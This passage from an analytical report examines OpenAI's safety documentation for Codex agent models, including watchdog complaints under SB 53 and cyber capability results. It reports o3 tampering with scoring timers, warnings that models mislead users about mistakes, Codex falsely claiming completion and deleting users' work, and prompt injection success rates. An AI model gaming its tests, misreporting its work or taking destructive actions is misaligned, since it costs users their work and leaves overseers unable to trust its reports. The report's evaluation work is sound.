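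SB 53 may also have ended the White House commitment on reporting, because the companies intended their 2023 promises to last only until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text of the commitments does not specify whether a state law counts.

### The Midas Project's complaint

SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, so a developer can now break the law by breaking a voluntary promise in its framework. The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of doing this in February 2026 with a later Codex model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The complaint was about safeguards, not a missing system card, because OpenAI had released one with the model.

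In that card, OpenAI said it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity, the first launch it had handled that way. It had no definitive evidence that the model reached the threshold but could not rule it out. The Midas Project said this level required safeguards against misalignment, which protect against the model itself deceiving people or sabotaging work, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place before deployment (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

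OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. It said the extra safeguards were needed only when High cybersecurity capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. Its tests had not shown long-range autonomy, although it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project countered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also said the text did not look ambiguous.

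The framework's wording mostly supports the critics. In its table of Tracked Categories, "in conjunction with" appears in the description of the cybersecurity risk, but the list of required safeguards next to it has no such condition. However, that list requires misalignment safeguards for "large-scale internal deployment" and misuse safeguards for external deployment. Whether OpenAI broke the rule therefore depends partly on how it used the model internally, which cannot be inferred from the public release.

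The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and there is no known public finding on the complaint. The state did sue OpenAI in November 2026, but over cybersecurity incidents. The California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

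A second complaint from the Midas Project is more relevant to the Codex addendum. In September, the group said that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

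## Whether a base model's card can cover an agent

OpenAI's promises do not settle whether o3's test results were good evidence about codex-1, but one can reasonably argue that they were. Codex-1 was a version of o3 that came out a month later, and its extra training was in ordinary programming, which was unlikely to teach it new skills in biology. OpenAI reported that codex-1 did about as well as o3 on SWE-bench. Codex-1 also worked in a container with no internet connection, so it had less access to the outside world than o3 had in ChatGPT, where it could browse the web.

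OpenAI had also tested o3 as an agent. In many of the o3 card's tests, the model ran commands, read the output and decided what to do next, much as codex-1 does in Codex. Readers can learn a fair amount about an agent from such results.

### What the o3 card covers

For the cybersecurity tests, OpenAI gave o3 a Linux machine with common hacking tools. The model tried more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a flaw in a program or system to find hidden text. With 12 attempts at each, o3 solved 89% of the high-school challenges, 68% of the college ones and 59% of the professional ones.

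o3 did much worse on the cyber range, a set of simulated networks where the model has to plan and carry out a whole attack. OpenAI built two scenarios, one imitating a small online shop's network and the other containing only two machines. o3 solved neither scenario unaided or with a rough plan as a hint. It succeeded only when OpenAI supplied part of the attack code.

Pattern Labs, now called Irregular, tested o3 on its own challenges. The model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the four hard ones. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

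The self-improvement tests measure how well a model can do the work of an AI researcher. o3's results varied widely with the difficulty of the task.

| Test | Task | o3's score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real software problems from GitHub | 71% (a version trained to answer even unsafe requests) |
| OpenAI PRs | Reproduce code changes by OpenAI's own staff | 44% |
| PaperBench | Reproduce AI research papers from scratch | 18% |

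METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for catastrophic risks, estimated that o3 could complete tasks about an hour and a half long with 50% reliability. METR also caught the model cheating in roughly 1% of attempts. In one task, which was to make a program run faster, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for example by changing the timer. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thought o3 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. But it warned that the model might mislead users about its mistakes and leave them with faulty code. The American and British governments' AI safety institutes also had early access, though the card does not include their findings.

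The o3 results with the widest safety margins carry over best to codex-1. Codex-1 would have needed a large improvement to go from failing the cyber range with hints to attacking real networks unaided. The margin is narrower in biology, where OpenAI wrote in the o3 card that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A small gain might have mattered there, though training in programming was unlikely to produce one. METR's and Apollo's findings about cheating and deception carry over least, because OpenAI trained codex-1 specifically to report its work differently.

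### The December 2024 comparison

The o3 card covers the April 2025 model, but OpenAI compared codex-1 with the December 2024 preview. ARC Prize tested both versions of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles. The December preview scored 76% with a low computing budget and 88% with a high one. The April model scored 41% on its low reasoning setting and 53% on medium.

Those scores exaggerate the difference. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview had used more computing power than the released model offers, and that it had been trained on 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. The puzzles also don't test which version was better at hacking.

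OpenAI could easily have avoided the mismatch. The o3 card has a SWE-bench result for the April model, and the addendum cites the Codex launch post, where OpenAI charted codex-1's results. OpenAI seems to have run both tests on the same 477 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The reference to December may have been a slip, but readers had to rely on it.

### Whether coding training changes other skills

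OpenAI warned in the o3 card that its test results were a lower bound and that fine-tuning could bring out behaviour the tests had missed. It published no cybersecurity results for codex-1, so nobody outside the company can check whether that happened, though later Codex models provide some indirect evidence.

The closest parallel is GPT-5-Codex. In its September 2025 addendum, OpenAI wrote that the model's extra training emphasised "human-like coding style", almost the same description it had given for codex-1. Yet it also reported a significant improvement in capture-the-flag and cyber range tests, without giving scores. OpenAI published some of the scores two months later in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025). GPT-5-Codex had passed two cyber range scenarios that GPT-5 had failed, including the two-machine scenario that o3 had also failed.

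The table compares general models with the versions OpenAI tuned for Codex. The figures come from that November card, the December 2025 addendum for GPT-5.2-Codex, and OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

| Test | General model | Codex version |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber range, OpenAI | GPT-5: 0 of 4 | GPT-5-Codex: 2 of 4 |
| Cyber range, OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 7 of 11 | GPT-5.2-Codex: 8 of 11 |
| Network attacks, Irregular | GPT-5.2: 100% | GPT-5.2-Codex: 68% |
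| Finding and exploiting flaws, Irregular | GPT-5.2: 80% | GPT-5.2-Codex: 75% |
| Ability to sabotage other AI models, Apollo | GPT-5.2: 0.75 | GPT-5.2-Codex: 0.66 |
| Compliance with cybersecurity policy, OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 0.966 | GPT-5.2-Codex: 0.921 |

Coding training had mixed effects on the models' hacking ability. GPT-5.2-Codex did slightly better than its base model on OpenAI's cyber range but much worse on Irregular's network attack tests. It also followed OpenAI's policy on cybersecurity requests a little less reliably.

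Some of these gaps are probably noise. OpenAI counts a cyber range scenario as a pass if the model succeeds at least once in 16 trials, so one lucky run can change the result. GPT-5.2-Codex got its extra pass through a route the designers had not intended. Irregular scored that model at 79% on network attacks in December, but at 68% when it reran its challenges for the February card. A five-point gap between two models means little, though a 32-point gap is harder to dismiss.

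Tuning did not change OpenAI's verdict on cybersecurity in either family. GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex were both below the High threshold, as were GPT-5.2-Codex and the earlier models in its series. That supports the Safety Advisory Group's conclusion about codex-1, whose base model had done badly on the cyber range. It gives less support to OpenAI's broader claim that codex-1's capability profile had not changed substantially. OpenAI would have needed to rerun the cybersecurity tests to show that.

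OpenAI could not rely on a parent model's cybersecurity rating for GPT-5.3-Codex, since no earlier general model had been rated High in that area. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because the model was the company's first to pass its thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests.

### Failures that appear only in an agent

Capability tests can miss a serious fault in an agent even when they involve real coding work. SWE-bench and OpenAI PRs use hidden tests to check whether the model's code works, so a model that fails and admits it gets the same score as one that fails and claims success. OpenAI could have run both evaluations on o3 many times without learning how often it misreported its work.

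OpenAI discovered Codex's false reports only by giving Codex itself impossible tasks. Apollo had warned of something similar a month before, but the addendum's test, unlike that warning, measured how often Codex users should expect false reports. This is the best argument for testing agents separately, and it is to the addendum's credit that OpenAI did not rely on o3's card here.

OpenAI later discovered another fault of this kind. Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions, such as deleting files or discarding changes, when a user had edited the code during a task. A vague request like "clean the folder" could also lead to lost work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits during training, and it rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. It then built a test of whether models avoid destructive actions:

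- GPT-5-Codex: 0.66
- GPT-5.1-Codex: 0.70
- GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: 0.75
- GPT-5.2-Codex: 0.76

The May addendum had no test for accidental data loss. OpenAI first published scores for this in November 2025, two months after releasing GPT-5-Codex. It reported no new results for the addendum's test for false claims of completion in its September, November or December documents, so readers cannot tell whether later models kept codex-1's improvement.

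### Internet access after 18 days

The sandbox was central to OpenAI's case that Codex was safe. On 3 June 2025, 18 days after launch, OpenAI let users give the agent internet access while it worked, and added a notice to the launch post. Access was off by default. Users had to enable it for each environment and could choose which domains to allow, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for ‘Legitimate Tasks’* adds that only Plus, Pro and Team subscribers could enable access.

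OpenAI made the change because the agent sometimes needed a software package that the user had forgotten to install during setup, and it could not fetch one. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that there were "complex tradeoffs" and that people should read about the risks carefully. Willison (2025), in *Codex agent internet access*, noted that OpenAI's new documentation warned of prompt injection and the theft of code or secrets.

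The May test results were still some evidence of how well codex-1 itself resisted attack. But about 2 in 100 of OpenAI's planted instructions had worked, and with internet access on, a successful one might now leak the user's code. Codex could also encounter malicious text on web pages.

OpenAI did not revise the addendum. In February 2026 the document still described a container without internet access. The web page presenting it (OpenAI, 2025) still did so in June 2026, with no note about the change. A dated report can fairly describe a product as it was at the time, but a one-line correction would have helped later readers.

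The September addendum described the new setting and its risks, including leaked credentials and the use of code with restrictive licences. OpenAI advised users to allow only trusted domains. For its prompt injection test, it gave the same two example attacks as in May and did not say whether the agent had internet access. It published no separate results for codex-1 with internet access on.

Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, shows how much the setting can matter. A week after the Codex launch, OpenAI (2025) moved Operator to its own version of o3 and published an addendum. In OpenAI's tests, that model was susceptible to 20% of prompt injections, not counting a separate monitor that pauses the agent when something on the screen looks suspicious. The attacks differed from those in the Codex tests, so the tenfold gap between the two figures does not measure how much more resistant codex-1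 was. o3's own card has no test of instructions planted in web pages or files, so neither figure could have come from it.

OpenAI wrote that o3 Operator "inherits" o3's ratings below the High threshold because it had little extra training and no built-in access to a coding environment or terminal. Codex-1 had access to both, so this reasoning applies poorly to Codex. OpenAI also ran its biology tests on o3 Operator and found that it did worse than o3. It gave no scores, but it reported even less for codex-1.

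### Whether the form of a card matters

OpenAI has used both addenda and standalone cards for its agents since May 2025.

| Model and date | Form | Length | Tests in the Tracked Categories | Outside safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| codex-1, May 2025 | Addendum | 8 pages | SWE-bench comparison, no score | None reported |
| o3 Operator, May 2025 | Addendum | 5 pages | Biology, no scores | None reported |
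| GPT-5-Codex, September 2025 | Addendum | 7 pages | Cybersecurity, no scores | None reported |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | Standalone | At least 26 pages | All three categories | Irregular, METR, Apollo |
| GPT-5.2-Codex, December 2025 | Addendum | 21 pages | All three categories | Irregular |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Standalone | Web page | All three categories | Irregular, Apollo |

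Both standalone cards cover severe risks thoroughly, but so does the December addendum. A document's date is a better guide to its coverage than whether it is a standalone card or an addendum. Every document in the table from November 2025 onwards has results for all three categories. OpenAI was then expecting its models to reach the High threshold in cybersecurity soon, which gave it a reason to publish more.

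OpenAI seems to choose between an addendum and a separate card based on which model the new one is built from. It wrote addenda for versions of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which already had cards. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used an updated base model, and GPT-5.3-Codex combined the strengths of two earlier models, so neither had an obvious existing card to extend.

Longer documents did not always cover the agent itself better. In the introduction to the December addendum, OpenAI promised details of its training against prompt injection, but the document has no section on it. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex inside Codex CLI, which was closer to real use than testing it through OpenAI's API. But Irregular switched off the sandbox and the requests for user approval so that the agent could run unattended. The results are useful for judging what an attacker could do with the model, but much less useful for judging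 the protections an ordinary user has.

### Codex in OpenAI's 2026 model reports

By September 2026, OpenAI was using Codex tasks to assess its general models. Its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 Codex tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model. This partly solves the problem with the codex-1 addendum, because the base model's report now includes evidence from agent work. However, the tasks came from inside OpenAI, and customers may use Codex differently.

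OpenAI also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs of misalignment. OpenAI acknowledged in the model's system card that Astra's "monitorability", roughly how easily a monitor can detect bad behaviour, was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The extra monitoring may therefore catch less than it would have with the older model.
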